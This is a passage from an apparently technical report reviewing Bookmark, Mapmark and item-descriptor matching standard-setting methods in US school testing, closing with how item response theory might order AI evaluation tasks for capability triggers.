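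Panelists can converge without changing their average bookmark. Olsen and Smith (2008), in *Cross Validating Modified Angoff and Bookmark Standard Setting*, describe a panel of five experts for a US home inspector certification exam. The panel met by audio conference and placed bookmarks in a booklet of 120 multiple-choice items. The average bookmark was at 81 items in both rounds, but the reported standard error fell from 10.89 to 2.54 after discussion. (The score ranges printed beside these figures imply a smaller fall, from about 5.5 to 3.8.) A separate Angoff panel of eight raised its average from 62 items to 85 between rounds.

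The Bookmark panelists may have persuaded one another about particular items, or the outliers may simply have moved toward the middle. Either explanation could produce the same average and standard error. To tell them apart, it would be better to record each panelist's view of the disputed items before and after discussion, and compare both with the success rates of examinees near the cut.

Olsen and Smith gave the panel no response probability, so the study doesn't test how panelists use one of 67 percent. They asked panelists to mark the point where answers change from mostly correct to mostly incorrect. The word "mostly" lets panelists ignore an isolated item that seems out of place. In the mathematics example, the panelist could ignore page 9 and mark page 13. The instruction is easy to apply when one item is in dispute, but it helps little when a panelist's yes and no answers alternate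 over ten pages.

Facilitators can instead ask for a range, from the first item that gets a no to the last that gets a yes. The panelist in the example would report pages 9 to 12, and the width of the range would show how much the disputed order matters. Facilitators can also remove disputed items, as AQA did with the four that behaved differently on the two papers. This makes the booklet easier to use, but it leaves a wider gap between neighboring items, which increases the possible rounding error in the cut score. It may also remove the only item on a topic. A third option is to have panelists match every item to a performance-level description.

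### Rasch analyses of the judges

The kind of Rasch model that Engelhard fitted to the Michigan panelists' judgments can also be used to measure how far panelists agree. In *Evaluating Bookmark Judgments* (2007), Engelhard analyses an example in which six panelists assign each of five items to one of four performance levels. On the four items where the panelists weren't unanimous, pairs of panelists agreed 48 percent of the time, compared with 39.6 percent expected under the model. Individual panelists' agreement ranged from 40 to 56 percent. Ferdous and Plake, who supplied the example, had reported figures equivalent to 64 percent agreement, which is higher partly because their index included the unanimous item.

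The same approach can show where a panel's judgments are least predictable. For the Michigan session, *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments* reports the most disagreement in the first round, for the lowest level, where the outfit statistic was 3.00. Outfit measures how far judgments depart from the model's predictions, giving extra weight to surprising ones. Its expected value is 1, so these judgments were far more erratic than the model predicted.

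These analyses can help identify unusually severe panelists or an unclear boundary between levels, but ordinary bookmarks contain almost no information about disordinality. A bookmark assigns every page before it to one level and every page after it to a higher one, so a panelist's levels can never fall from one page to the next. A panelist who thinks page 9 is misplaced but puts the bookmark on page 13 leaves the same record as one who chooses page 13 and accepts the whole order. Panelists can therefore place their bookmarks close together even if they disagree with the item order. To measure disordinality, organisers need a separate judgment on each item, at least for the pages around the bookmark.

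### Errors by judges and gaps in the scale

Data on which of two items more examinees answer correctly should usually override panelists' judgment. The New South Wales teachers were badly wrong about item 16 despite their experience, which is a good reason to show panelists real success rates before they make a final judgment.

The booklet's order is based on the results of a whole population, but the standard concerns people near the cut. Organisers could check a disputed pair of items by comparing success rates on them among examinees with total scores close to the proposed cut. With 500 such examinees, the standard error of each rate would be about 2 percentage points. Organisers could repeat the comparison for schools with different curricula, or for Foundation and Higher candidates. If no group's results match the order the panelist expects, the panelist is probably mistaken. If one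 group's results do, the single scale has left out a real difference between examinees, and training the panelist to accept the printed order would hide it.

Success rates can't resolve every disagreement about item order, because panelists also care about what examinees need to know. Lin quotes Zieky's objection that the Bookmark method doesn't let panelists separate items by importance or relevance to a job. In mathematics, for example, problem-solving items tend to be hard and to come after the bookmark, even if panelists consider them more important than the factual items before it.

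The US National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees NAEP, faced this problem when it tried to set scores for entry to job training. *A Study of "Irrelevant" Items* (Loomis, 2012) describes panels of job trainers who used a modified Bookmark method with NAEP's tests for 17- and 18-year-olds. Many trainers said that items were irrelevant to their programmes. The organisers told them to put the bookmark before a run of irrelevant items if the first relevant item after it was too hard.

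In a follow-up exercise, a panel of computer support trainers and a panel of heating and air-conditioning trainers reviewed the same 111 mathematics items and marked those they considered irrelevant. Each score point on a written question counted as a separate item. Most of the computer support panel marked 65 items as irrelevant, and most of the heating panel marked 41. About 36 items were on both lists, whereas chance alone would produce about 24. This overlap suggests that the trainers were responding to something in the items and not just expressing frustration.

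But their judgments weren't very stable. Individual heating trainers rejected from 6 to 83 percent of the items. Members of the first computer support panel each rejected 51 to 69 percent, while members of a second, who judged a pool designed to be statistically equivalent, each rejected only 10 to 17 percent. Loomis notes that trainers found it hard to tell an irrelevant item from one that was merely too difficult.

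The trainers then set a separate cut for each area of mathematics, such as algebra or measurement. For the two computer support panels, the weighted averages of these cuts were within two points of the original cut scores. For the heating panel, the average was 412, 16 points above the original cut score of 396. Two panels for the same occupation had differed by as much as 20 points, so the increase could reflect ordinary variation. Still, 85 percent of the trainers who responded said separate bookmarks helped them represent the requirements more accurately. The Governing Board didn't adopt any of the job-training cut scores as reference points on the NAEP scale, because they conflicted with other evidence and often differed between panels for the same occupation.

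## Use in US state testing

Unlike the Governing Board, which was free to drop its job-training cut scores, US states needed cut scores for their school tests because the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required them to report how many students were proficient in reading and mathematics. The Bookmark method, then five years old, suited this work well. State records show how the method performs when real decisions depend on it, although its popularity is weak evidence that the cut scores are right.

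### Why the method suited the states

Under the Act, schools had to make "adequate yearly progress", meaning enough of their students had to pass the state tests. Rotherham's *Making the Cut* (2006) notes that schools that kept missing their targets faced serious consequences. The California Department of Education (2014) warned that describing a student only by an achievement level oversimplifies, but federal law required the levels. This requirement outlasted the Act, and WestEd's *Peer Review of State Assessment Administration* (2019) explains that states must still submit their reading and mathematics tests for grades 3 to 8 and high school to federal review.

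A state that tests two subjects in seven grades and reports four levels needs 42 cut scores. Placing a bookmark for each one was much less work than making Angoff estimates for every item. Lin reports that in the 2002 study by Buckendahl and colleagues, teachers placed their bookmarks faster than another group completed a simplified Angoff task.

State tests mixed multiple-choice questions with questions that required written answers. The National Research Council reports that when NAEP used a separate method for each format, the cut scores differed widely and experts disagreed about how to reconcile them. A Bookmark booklet puts both formats on one scale. It can also combine several versions of a test, up to about 110 score points, according to Lin. States already used item response theory to scale their tests, so they had the item difficulties before any panel met.

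Commercial ties may also have helped the method spread. Rotherham says the test publisher CTB/McGraw-Hill developed it, so a state that hired the company could get both its tests and its standard-setting method from the same supplier.

### How many states used it

The National Research Council cites a 2001 estimate that more than half the states used the Bookmark method. Lin gives 31 states and Rotherham gives "more than 28", but both figures come from Wisconsin's education department, so they aren't independent counts. Khairani and Nordin cite a survey that found at least 31 states using the method since 2003. The method's developers say that a majority of states had used it for at least one testing programme by 2012.

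These figures don't show how much each state relied on the method. Oregon and South Carolina would each add one to the total, though they used it to different extents. The State of Oregon's *Bookmark standard setting technical report 2006 for reading/literature and mathematics* (2007) covers several grades and also includes science, while South Carolina's 2017 session set one cut score for one grade.

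Evidence of more recent use comes from individual programmes. Smarter Balanced, a consortium of states that share a set of tests, used the method in 2014, and North Carolina used it in 2019. States still ask teachers to recommend cut scores when a test changes. Kansas, for example, planned to convene teachers in June 2025, before a state board vote in August (The Sentinel, 2025). But teacher panels can use many methods, so plans like this don't show how common the Bookmark method still is.

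Smarter Balanced's *Achievement Level Setting Final Report* (2015) treats the adoption of Bookmark cut scores as proof that the method is useful. Adoption shows that education boards found the results acceptable and the process defensible, but a board can adopt a cut score after checking little beyond the procedure. Engelhard cites broader criteria that Hambleton and Pitoniak proposed in 2006. These include whether the organisers ran and documented the session well, whether panelists were consistent, and whether the results are reasonable and agree with those of other methods.

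Rotherham, who sat on Virginia's Board of Education, says boards also face pressure to lower passing scores because state policymakers want to look good. In 2006 his organisation searched state websites and couldn't readily find the raw cut scores for 20 of the 50 states, which made public scrutiny difficult.

The Center for Assessment (2021) describes research that found cut scores very lenient in some states and stringent in others, compared with NAEP's. It warns that states also had different content standards, tests and definitions of "proficient", so the variation in cut scores doesn't show that the Bookmark method failed, though it does show that the method's wide use did not give states a common standard.

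### South Carolina's reading cut of 2017

South Carolina's Read to Succeed Act requires schools to hold back third-graders who score at the lowest level in reading, with some exemptions. The state needed a cut score between that level, called "Not Met 1", and the one above it. Data Recognition Corporation's *Reading Grade 3 Standard Setting Report* describes the session the company ran in February 2017 and lists the difficulty of all 49 items in the booklet.

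The 25 panelists sat at five tables. About two thirds were classroom teachers, and the median panelist had 15 years' experience in education. They discussed the level descriptions, wrote profiles of students just above the cut, and took the test themselves. The agenda allowed 105 minutes for the first round of bookmarks and 45 minutes for each of the other two rounds.

The panelists had to place the bookmark on the last item that 50 out of 100 borderline students would answer correctly. The organisers thus expressed the 50 percent response probability as a frequency, the form that Katz's evidence favours. For each round, the table gives the median of the five groups' median page numbers and the RP50 location of the item on that page.

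| Round | Median page | Range of panelists' pages | Location in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2–16 | −1.24 |
| 2 | 10 | 5–14 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 5–11 | −1.55 |

The move from page 12 to page 10 lowered the cut score by only 0.01 logits, because the items on those pages are almost equally difficult. The move from page 10 to page 6 lowered it by 0.31 logits.

Before making that larger move, the panelists heard each table's reasons and saw what percentage of students would fall into the lowest level. The final cut placed 5.3 percent there. The record doesn't show whether the other tables' arguments persuaded them or they were reluctant to hold back too many children. Lin cites Cizek's warning that impact data and group discussion pull standards toward students' current performance.

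The reported standard error of the cut score, based on the second-round bookmarks, is 0.03 logits. The same panelists moved the cut by ten times that amount in the third round. Measurement error in an individual student's score is even larger, at 0.43 logits near the cut, so a student whose true ability is 0.43 logits above the cut would score below it about one time in six.

Under RP67, this booklet could not have produced the recommended cut of −1.55. Its easiest item has a difficulty of −1.94, which puts the item's RP67 location at −1.23. A student exactly at the cut has only a 59 percent chance of answering that item correctly. If the panelists had still marked page 6 under RP67, the cut would have been −0.85. The choice of 50 percent therefore made a lower standard possible, regardless of whether the panelists would have moved their bookmarks under RP67.

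According to the Rasch model, a student at the cut would answer about 13 of the 49 items correctly. If every item were a four-option multiple-choice question, blind guessing would produce about 12 correct answers. A low score makes sense for a cut meant to identify the weakest readers, but the Rasch model does not account for guessing, which matters most for these students.

### Other programmes that used 50 percent

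States do not all follow RP67, which some supporters defend as a fixed convention. Like South Carolina, Smarter Balanced used 50 percent, which its technical committee had advised. It notes that users of the method have chosen 50, 60, 67 and other percentages. *Observation and Report on North Carolina End-of Grade (3-8), End-of-Course* (Cizek, 2019) describes a session in which 58 educators used 50 percent to set mathematics standards.

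In one of the largest Bookmark sessions, 482 panelists met in Dallas in October 2014 to set three Smarter Balanced cut scores for each subject and grade, using booklets of at least 70 pages. Willhoft (2014) reports in *Review of Smarter Balanced Achievement Level Setting* that 97 percent of the panelists who answered were confident or very confident in their Level 3 bookmarks, and that the auditor considered the resulting standards defensible.

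The results for neighbouring grades were less reassuring. In English, the recommended Level 3 cut was 470 for fourth grade but 450 for fifth grade on the same scale, so a fifth-grader could reach Level 3 with a lower score than a fourth-grader needed. About 42 percent of fourth-graders, 64 percent of fifth-graders and 42 percent of sixth-graders would have reached Level 3. Each panel worked only on its own grade, and its members' confidence did not reveal the mismatch.

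A review panel of 64 people, drawn from the original panelists, then compared the cuts across grades and removed such reversals. It could change a cut only by a two-thirds vote. The states' education chiefs then considered the cuts alongside outside evidence about readiness for college. According to two participants cited by Education Week (2014), the final cuts were very close to the Dallas recommendations. Because the published standards also depended on committee votes and policy decisions, their acceptance can't be credited to the Bookmark method alone.

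Smarter Balanced also let people place a Level 3 bookmark online, without the extensive training and discussion that the Dallas panelists had. About 10,100 people registered and 2,660 finished. The Dallas panels set a higher cut in 9 of the 14 combinations of subject and grade. The largest gap in English was in seventh grade, where 55 percent of students would have reached the online cut and 40 percent the Dallas cut. The Dallas panelists saw the online results during their session, so the two sets of cuts aren't fully independent, and the gaps might otherwise have been larger.

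### What the research had and had not shown

By 2006, states had been using the Bookmark method to judge schools for several years. That year, Karantonis and Sireci reviewed the published and unpublished research on the method. They found that it was one of the most popular ways to set standards, but that research supporting it was scarce. They also identified several strengths and listed questions for further study.

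Researchers have since filled part of the gap, but much of their work, including the experiments by Clauser, Baldwin and their colleagues, exposed weaknesses in the method rather than supporting it.

The experiments and simulations did not test whether the method classifies students correctly. Lin rated the method against ten criteria in 2006 and gave it the lowest mark for evidence of correct classification. To get that evidence, researchers would have to follow students from both sides of a cut score and compare their later performance. Lin thinks such studies are difficult after students leave school but more feasible in the lower grades, where the next year's results are available. He notes that other standard-setting methods also lack this evidence.

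Some programmes use other tests as a partial substitute. The item maps for Smarter Balanced's eleventh-grade panels marked the region that corresponded to college-readiness scores on the ACT, a US admissions test. The Center for Assessment suggests that a state which defines "proficient" as on track for college might use ACT or SAT benchmarks in the same way. Showing panelists a benchmark can keep them from setting an implausible standard, but if their cut score then agrees with the benchmark, that agreement is not independent confirmation.

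Outside observers mostly provide evidence about procedure. Cizek observed the North Carolina workshop under a contract with the state, which he also served as a technical adviser. He recorded departures from the plan, including having panelists try a few items rather than take a full test. He concluded that the workshop had produced valid and reliable recommendations, provided that the panelists' evaluations gave no reason to think otherwise.

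### Conditions that made the method feasible

State testing gave the Bookmark method a large supply of data. Smarter Balanced used the answers of 4.2 million students to its 2014 field-test items. With thousands of answers to each item, statistical error in the estimated item difficulties is negligible. States collect such data through annual testing anyway, so they didn't have to recruit students just to order the items in a booklet by difficulty.

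The items and the level descriptions also came from the same content standards, so panelists could connect an item to a skill that schools were supposed to teach. Smarter Balanced's specialists chose booklet items to match a content plan and excluded those that worked differently for different groups of students.

In a later review, Smarter Balanced (2017) asked educators to check the cut scores for grades 9 and 10, which had been interpolated from those for grades 8 and 11. No level descriptions existed for grades 9 and 10. The ten mathematics panelists each rated six cuts, and they agreed that a cut was reasonable in only 7 of the 60 ratings, even after the panel had adjusted some of the cuts. Their main concern was that expectations for ninth- and tenth-graders were not clearly defined. The English panel endorsed its cuts, perhaps because the English content standards treat the two grades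 as a single unit.

Finally, most panelists were educators who knew students like those they had to judge. In the study by Buckendahl and colleagues, each teacher pictured a barely proficient student they had taught. But even teachers know only some kinds of students. In North Carolina, a separate panel used a version of the Angoff method to set standards for the state's alternate assessment. Some panelists worried about judging students outside the grades and populations they knew.

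## Trials of Mapmark and item-descriptor matching

Even with plentiful data and experienced teachers, a Bookmark panelist has to make a probability judgment, choose from the items in the booklet, and accept their order. Two other procedures keep the ordered booklet but change what panelists do with it. In Mapmark, panelists choose a point on the scale directly, after seeing the success rates it implies on groups of similar items. In item-descriptor matching, panelists decide which level's description each item fits, without making a probability judgment.

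### Mapmark's four rounds

ACT, a US testing company, developed Mapmark for NAEP's 2005 mathematics test for twelfth-graders. The test had become more demanding, so it needed a new scale and new achievement levels, according to *Mathematics Achievement Levels* from NCES, the federal agency for education statistics. In 2017, NAEP was still using its 1992 cut scores for all its other reading and mathematics tests, according to the National Academies.

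*Map-mark Standard Setting* (Schulz, 2004) reports that ACT first ran two field trials with 10 panelists each, a study with 20, and a pilot with about 20 for each of two methods. The four-day main meeting followed in November 2004. Schulz and Mitzel report that its 31 panelists, just over half of them teachers, set cuts for the Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels.

Each panelist had an ordered booklet and an item map. The map had a vertical scale, with one row for every three scale points and one column for each area of mathematics. Each item appeared at its RP67 location, so a wide gap between items showed up as empty space.

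Round 1 was close to an ordinary Bookmark session. Panelists spent nine hours working out the knowledge and skills the items required, then placed their bookmarks using a 67 percent probability. The trainers warned them that some items might seem out of order and told them to read past the first item that seemed too hard. They also told panelists to think of a range of possible bookmarks, with items the borderline student would surely master below it and items surely too hard above it.

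Round 2 introduced domain scores. ACT had sorted the items into 16 narrow content domains, such as basic operations or multistep problems. The domain score at ability θ is the average chance of success over the domain's n items:

D(θ) = (P₁(θ) + P₂(θ) + … + Pₙ(θ)) / n

For a question worth several points, the expected share of those points replaces P. The table gives some of the domain scores at the lowest, median and highest Proficient cuts from Round 1. The cuts are on a temporary scale that ACT used to keep the results confidential.

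| Domain | Lowest cut (55) | Median cut (72) | Highest cut (88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| Common data displays | 74% | 88% | 95% |
| Multistep problems | 20% | 45% | 73% |
| Geometric relationships | 3% | 8% | 40% |

For each domain, panelists said whether the score at the median cut was too high, too low, or about right for a borderline student. They then chose a new cut from a chart that listed the domain scores at each scale point. Because they could choose any whole number on the scale, they no longer had to round to an item's location, which removed the gap error.

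Domain scores also make the cut less dependent on single items. A panelist may think a cut requires mastery of angles because one item on angles is below it, but other items on angles may be much harder. Before using the domain scores, panelists judged whether each item resembled the others in its domain, and said it did 93 percent of the time.

In Round 3, panelists saw the new medians, spent about 90 minutes explaining their choices to one another, and chose again. Before Round 4, they saw what percentage of students would reach each level.

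### How far domain scores offset the response probability

The domain score at a given cut doesn't depend on the response probability, so it can reveal a cut that is too high or too low because panelists ignored the response probability. In the earlier five-item example, a panelist who leaves the bookmark on item 4 gets a cut of 0.10 under RP50, 0.81 under RP67 and 1.49 under RP80. If the five items form one domain, the domain scores at these cuts are 48, 62 and 74 percent. A panelist who thinks a borderline examinee should score 60 percent would raise the first cut and lower the other two, bringing all three to 0.70.

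In ACT's trials, cuts moved in these directions after Round 1, falling by 3 to 10 points in two studies that used RP67 and rising by 5 to 13 points when panelists used RP50. The final cuts still weren't comparable across the studies. Schulz and Mitzel estimate that the feedback can offset a difference in RP of about 10 percentage points or less, but RP50 and RP67 are 17 percentage points apart.

The way ACT presented the domain scores may also have reintroduced the response probability. At the main meeting, the charts highlighted domain scores of 67 percent, and in Round 3 the organisers asked panelists which domain scores should be at least that high. In the five-item example, a panelist who aimed for a domain score of 67 percent would set the cut at 1.06, compared with 0.20 for one who aimed for 50 percent.

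The main meeting's cuts barely changed after Round 1. By the end, the Basic median had risen two points and the Proficient median one point, while the Advanced median was the same. Schulz and Mitzel conclude that panelists were satisfied with the domain scores at their first cuts. But the forms asked panelists to judge the scores at the median cut, which may have encouraged them to stay near it. The pilot supports the conclusion more strongly, because its Basic and Proficient cuts started lower, rose a few points over the rounds, and finished very close to the main meeting's first-round cuts.

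Panelists were surprised and disappointed by how few students would reach each level, but none of the medians changed when they saw these percentages. In South Carolina, by contrast, panelists lowered the reading cut after seeing similar data. At each level, 23 of the 31 NAEP panelists endorsed the final cut. *More Than One-Half of Twelfth-Graders Perform at the Basic Level or Higher*, from The Nation's Report Card, reported that under the new levels, 61 percent of twelfth-graders scored at or above Basic in 2005 and 23 percent scored at or above Proficient.

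### The pilot's comparison with Angoff cuts

In the pilot, 21 panelists used Mapmark and 20 used a version of the Angoff method. Wyse compared the two groups' first-round cut scores, which were on a scale from 100 to 400. The Mapmark cut scores were lower by 6 points for Basic, 20 for Proficient and 6 for Advanced.

Wyse then estimated how much of this difference could come from errors in the two methods. For Mapmark, he measured the gap between each panelist's bookmarked item and the next one. These gaps were 1 to 4 points wide and could have lowered the cuts at the three levels by averages of no more than 1.7, 1.9 and 1.4 points. For the Angoff method, he converted each item rating into the ability it implied and compared that ability with the panelist's overall cut. At the Basic level, the implied abilities averaged 8.9 points below the cuts, a sign that the Angoff cut may have been too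 high. At the other two levels, the average discrepancy was less than a point.

| | Basic | Proficient | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapmark cut minus Angoff cut | −6 | −20 | −6 |
| Same difference after both corrections | +4.5 | −17.9 | −5.5 |

At the Basic level, one correction raises the Mapmark cut and the other lowers the Angoff cut, so together they change the difference by 10.5 points and leave Mapmark slightly higher. Wyse instead adds the two corrections with opposite signs and gets 7.2 points, close to the observed difference of 6. At the Proficient level, the corrections explain almost none of the difference. Wyse suggests that the two panels may have interpreted the Proficient description differently, or that Mapmark panelists stopped too early, as Schulz had argued.

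This comparison provides little evidence about Mapmark's distinctive features, because panelists don't see domain scores until Round 2. It does show that gap error was small with more than 100 items in each panelist's booklet, so letting panelists choose a scale value directly could have changed the cuts by only a point or two.

### Matching items to descriptions

Item-descriptor matching grew out of work on Maryland's school tests in the early 1990s. For each item, panelists decide which performance-level description best matches the knowledge and skills the item requires. Ferrara and colleagues argue that this suits teachers, who know their subject but, like most people, make errors when judging probabilities. Panelists also don't have to imagine a borderline examinee. If Katz is right that Bookmark panelists may judge items by features such as text length, many of them were already making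 a judgment that item-descriptor matching makes explicit.

A panelist's matches seldom follow the booklet's order exactly. Items at the front fit the lower description and items at the back fit the higher one, but the matches alternate in the middle, which is called the threshold region. This region starts at the first item that fits the higher description after a consistent run of lower matches, and ends just before the first run of three higher matches.

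In this invented example, one panelist matches ten items to either the Basic or the Proficient description. The items follow the Rasch model.

| Page | RP67 location | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.40 | Basic |
| 2 | −0.95 | Basic |
| 3 | −0.60 | Basic |
| 4 | −0.20 | Proficient |
| 5 | 0.05 | Basic |
| 6 | 0.30 | Proficient |
| 7 | 0.50 | Basic |
| 8 | 0.95 | Proficient |
| 9 | 1.40 | Proficient |
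| 10 | 1.90 | Proficient |

The matches on pages 4 and 7 are out of order. The threshold region starts on page 4 and ends on page 7, because pages 8 to 10 are the first run of three Proficient matches. Ferrara and colleagues give several ways to set the cut. They recommend having panelists review the region and choose the first item that fits the higher description better than the lower one. This panelist may decide on review that the item on page 4 is Basic and choose page 6. The last column assumes abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

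| Rule | Cut score | Population above the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the region's first and last items | 0.15 | 44% |
| Logistic regression on all ten matches | 0.17 | 43% |
| Panelist's choice of page 6 | 0.30 | 38% |
| First item above the region | 0.95 | 17% |

Logistic regression estimates the chance that an item at a given location fits the Proficient description, and the cut goes where that chance is 50 percent. In this example, the regression needs matches from outside the threshold region, because inside it the items matched to Proficient are easier on average than those matched to Basic.

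Suppose a Bookmark panelist took the same view of these items and expected a borderline Proficient student to master only the Basic ones. Under Lin's convention, the panelist would set the cut at −0.60 if they stopped at the first item that seemed too hard, and at 0.50 if they read on to page 8. In item-descriptor matching, the panelist records which items seem out of order, and the cut falls somewhere within that range.

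The run-of-three rule can be sensitive to a single match, however. If the panelist had matched page 9 to Basic, there would be no run of three Proficient items, and the region would extend to the end of the booklet. Its midpoint would move from 0.15 to 0.85 because of one item well above the original cut.

### Trials in end-of-course examinations

Ferrara and colleagues report two trials. The first took place in April 2000, when a large urban school district needed passing scores for two high school examinations, in science and English. Panelists had only one description, of a student who just passes, and marked each item "yes", "no" or "maybe" depending on whether it matched that description.

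The five science panelists whose results appear in the report identified widely different threshold regions. One region covered pages 24 to 32, while another covered pages 17 to 47. After discussion, the panelists agreed on a shared region from page 20 to page 41. Their individual cuts within it were 190, 191, 193, 200 and 200 on the score scale, and none would change their cut after further discussion.

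The organisers then showed the panelists pass rates, which ranged from 55 percent at a cut of 200 to 67 percent at 191. The organisers said they wanted some convergence, and asked which was the first item that students must answer correctly to show they knew enough science to pass. The panelists agreed on a point between pages 29 and 30, which gave a 64 percent pass rate. This agreement isn't good evidence for item-descriptor matching, because the panelists had already seen the pass rates and were answering a different question, much closer to the one in a Bookmark session.

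The second trial, in 2007, had three workshops that each set two cuts. The table gives the distance in pages between the highest and lowest cuts that individual panelists chose.

| Cut | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, Basic | 17 | 2 |
| Biology, Proficient | 17 | 12 |
| Environmental and earth science, Basic | 19 | 12 |
| Environmental and earth science, Proficient | 22 | 11 |
| English, Basic | 9 | 8 |
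| English, Proficient | 14 | 7 |

Ferrara and colleagues print 13 for the last figure, but the highest and lowest pages they list are 34 and 27. The medians moved by at most three and a half pages. Panelists therefore moved closer together without shifting much as a group, as in Olsen and Smith's Bookmark panel. Between rounds they saw one another's matches and the percentages of students at each level, so the convergence doesn't show that the matching task alone leads people to agree.

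Neither trial had a second panel judge the same test independently, and neither compared item-descriptor matching with another method. Ferrara and colleagues list the scarcity of research as a concern. Others have since used item-descriptor matching, including for an adult scientific literacy test described in a chapter of *Standard Setting in Education* (Blömeke and Gustafsson, 2017).

### Problems that matching leaves in place

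Ferrara and colleagues consider it an advantage that panelists never hear about the response probability (RP). But the statisticians still use one to locate the items. In the ten-item example, the midpoint cut is −0.56 under RP50, 0.15 under RP67 and 0.83 under RP80, even though the panelist's matches are the same. The share of the population above the cut falls from 71 to 44 to 20 percent. Bookmark panelists can try to compensate for a higher RP, but panelists in item-descriptor matching can't because they don't know what it is. Whoever chooses the RP therefore has even more influence over the result than in Bookmark. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of RP a policy decision and want policymakers and others affected to take part in it.

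When items differ in discrimination, changing the RP can also change their order, and therefore where the threshold region begins and ends. The 2000 trial ordered items by the percentage of students who answered them correctly, which doesn't require an RP, but it used RP50 to convert pages into scale scores.

Gaps between items matter less if the cut is the midpoint of the region, since a midpoint isn't systematically too low. Using the midpoint also reduces the effect of errors in item difficulty. If the item at one end of the region is 0.2 logits too high, the midpoint is only 0.1 too high, as long as the items stay in the same order. The recommended rule has neither advantage, because it puts the cut at the location of a single item.

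The matches may also understate how much panelists disagree with the item order. Panelists see the items from easiest to hardest, discuss why each is harder than the ones before it, and learn to expect a run of lower matches followed by a run of higher ones. So a panelist who is unsure about an item near the end of the order has good reason to match it to Proficient.

Even so, matching items to descriptions could suit capability triggers better than placing a bookmark does. A security expert can judge whether a task requires the skills named in a trigger without imagining a model that only just reaches it, and the 2000 trial shows that a single description is enough. The main risk is that an AI model may complete the task without using those skills, for example by recalling a published solution. Rubrics that rate the difficulty of AI tasks have the same problem.

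### Embedded standard setting

*Embedded Standard Setting* (Lewis and Cook, 2020) moves the matching to the item-writing stage, when writers decide which performance level each item should represent. After students take the test, statisticians calibrate the items and calculate the cuts that best fit the intended levels. Lewis, who helped develop the Bookmark method, and Cook argue that a well-designed test makes a separate standard-setting session redundant at best.

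If the matches in the ten-item example were the writers' intended levels, a perfect cut would have every Basic item below it and every Proficient item above it, but no cut does this. The simplest measure of inconsistency is the number of items on the wrong side, but it doesn't identify a single best cut here, because cuts between pages 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 each put two items on the wrong side. Adding up the misplaced items' distances from the cut works better. The total is smallest, at 0.70 logits, for any cut from 0.05 to 0.30. The middle of that range is 0.175, close to the results from the midpoint and logistic regression rules.

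The item writers choose each item's intended level before anyone has seen the data, so the booklet's order can't influence them. If the items intended for higher levels turn out to be harder, that supports both the level descriptions and the items. Evaluators of AI systems could do the same by recording which capability level each task is meant to represent before any model attempts it.

But the calculation produces a cut even when the intended levels match the items' difficulty poorly. If the writers had labelled the ten items at random, some cut would still have had the smallest total. Kim and Cai (2025), who study the method in tests of English language proficiency, call the match between item difficulties and intended levels fundamental to its validity. Item writers may be no better at predicting difficulty than the New South Wales teachers were. An agency would therefore need to report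 how many items ended up on the wrong side of the cut, and by how much. If statisticians use a response probability to locate the items, the result still depends on it, because adding 0.71 logits to every location raises the best-fitting cut by the same amount.

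## Item response data from AI systems

The Bookmark method and related methods start from items with reliable difficulty estimates. School testing programmes get these estimates from the responses of thousands of students. An evaluator who wanted an ordered booklet of AI tasks would have to get them from the responses of AI models.

The fitting works the same way. The evaluator runs every model on every task and records the results in a response matrix, with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure in each cell. A program then finds the abilities, difficulties and (in the two-parameter model) discriminations that make the recorded pattern most probable.

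A school test has far more test takers than items, while an AI benchmark usually has more items than test takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the largest item response analysis of AI safety benchmarks so far, used 192 models and 5,067 items. Two of its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed a more typical data set of 81 models and 398 items.

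### Few test takers and many tasks

With fewer test takers, each estimated difficulty has a larger error. The table uses the Rasch formula from the section on simulations, again assuming that P(1 − P), the chance of success times the chance of failure, averages 0.2.

| Test takers | Standard error in logits | Chance that two tasks 0.5 logits apart appear in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.65 | 29% |
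| 30 | 0.41 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 6% |
| 192 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | almost none |

These figures are too optimistic for tasks that few models complete. If only one of 30 models completes a task, P(1 − P) averages about 0.03 and the standard error is at least one logit. The tasks that matter most, those near a capability trigger, will often be like this because the trigger describes something few models can do yet.

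In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test how well IRT models can be fitted. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated response matrices under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the known values with four estimation tools. Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item properties that best explain the results, averaged over the likely abilities of the test takers. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values. Variational inference replaces the exact calculation with a faster approximation. The fourth tool is a neural network.

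Across 18,000 conditions, classical tools were sometimes impossible to run on large benchmarks. Tools that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. Both situations are common in AI data. Abilities tend to cluster, for instance when several developers release similar models at about the same time.

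*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that study's practical advice that thirty test takers are too few to estimate item properties well, and that evaluators should check their own case by simulation. They fit the item response model to the real results, use the fitted values to simulate results for the same number of AI systems, fit the model again to the simulated results, and compare the two sets of item difficulties.

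Bulut followed this advice with simulated leaderboards of 27 to 54 test takers and a Rasch-type model. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Because the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, that correlation still leaves a typical error of about 0.4 logits. An error of that size hardly affects a ranking of 500 tasks, but it matters considerably when the location of a single task becomes the cut score.

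*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated item difficulties from 12 models, then estimated them again with each model removed in turn. On every benchmark, the new difficulties correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or more on average, so no single model determines the scale. But any two of these fits share at least ten models, so they would agree closely even if a different set of 12 models ordered the items differently.

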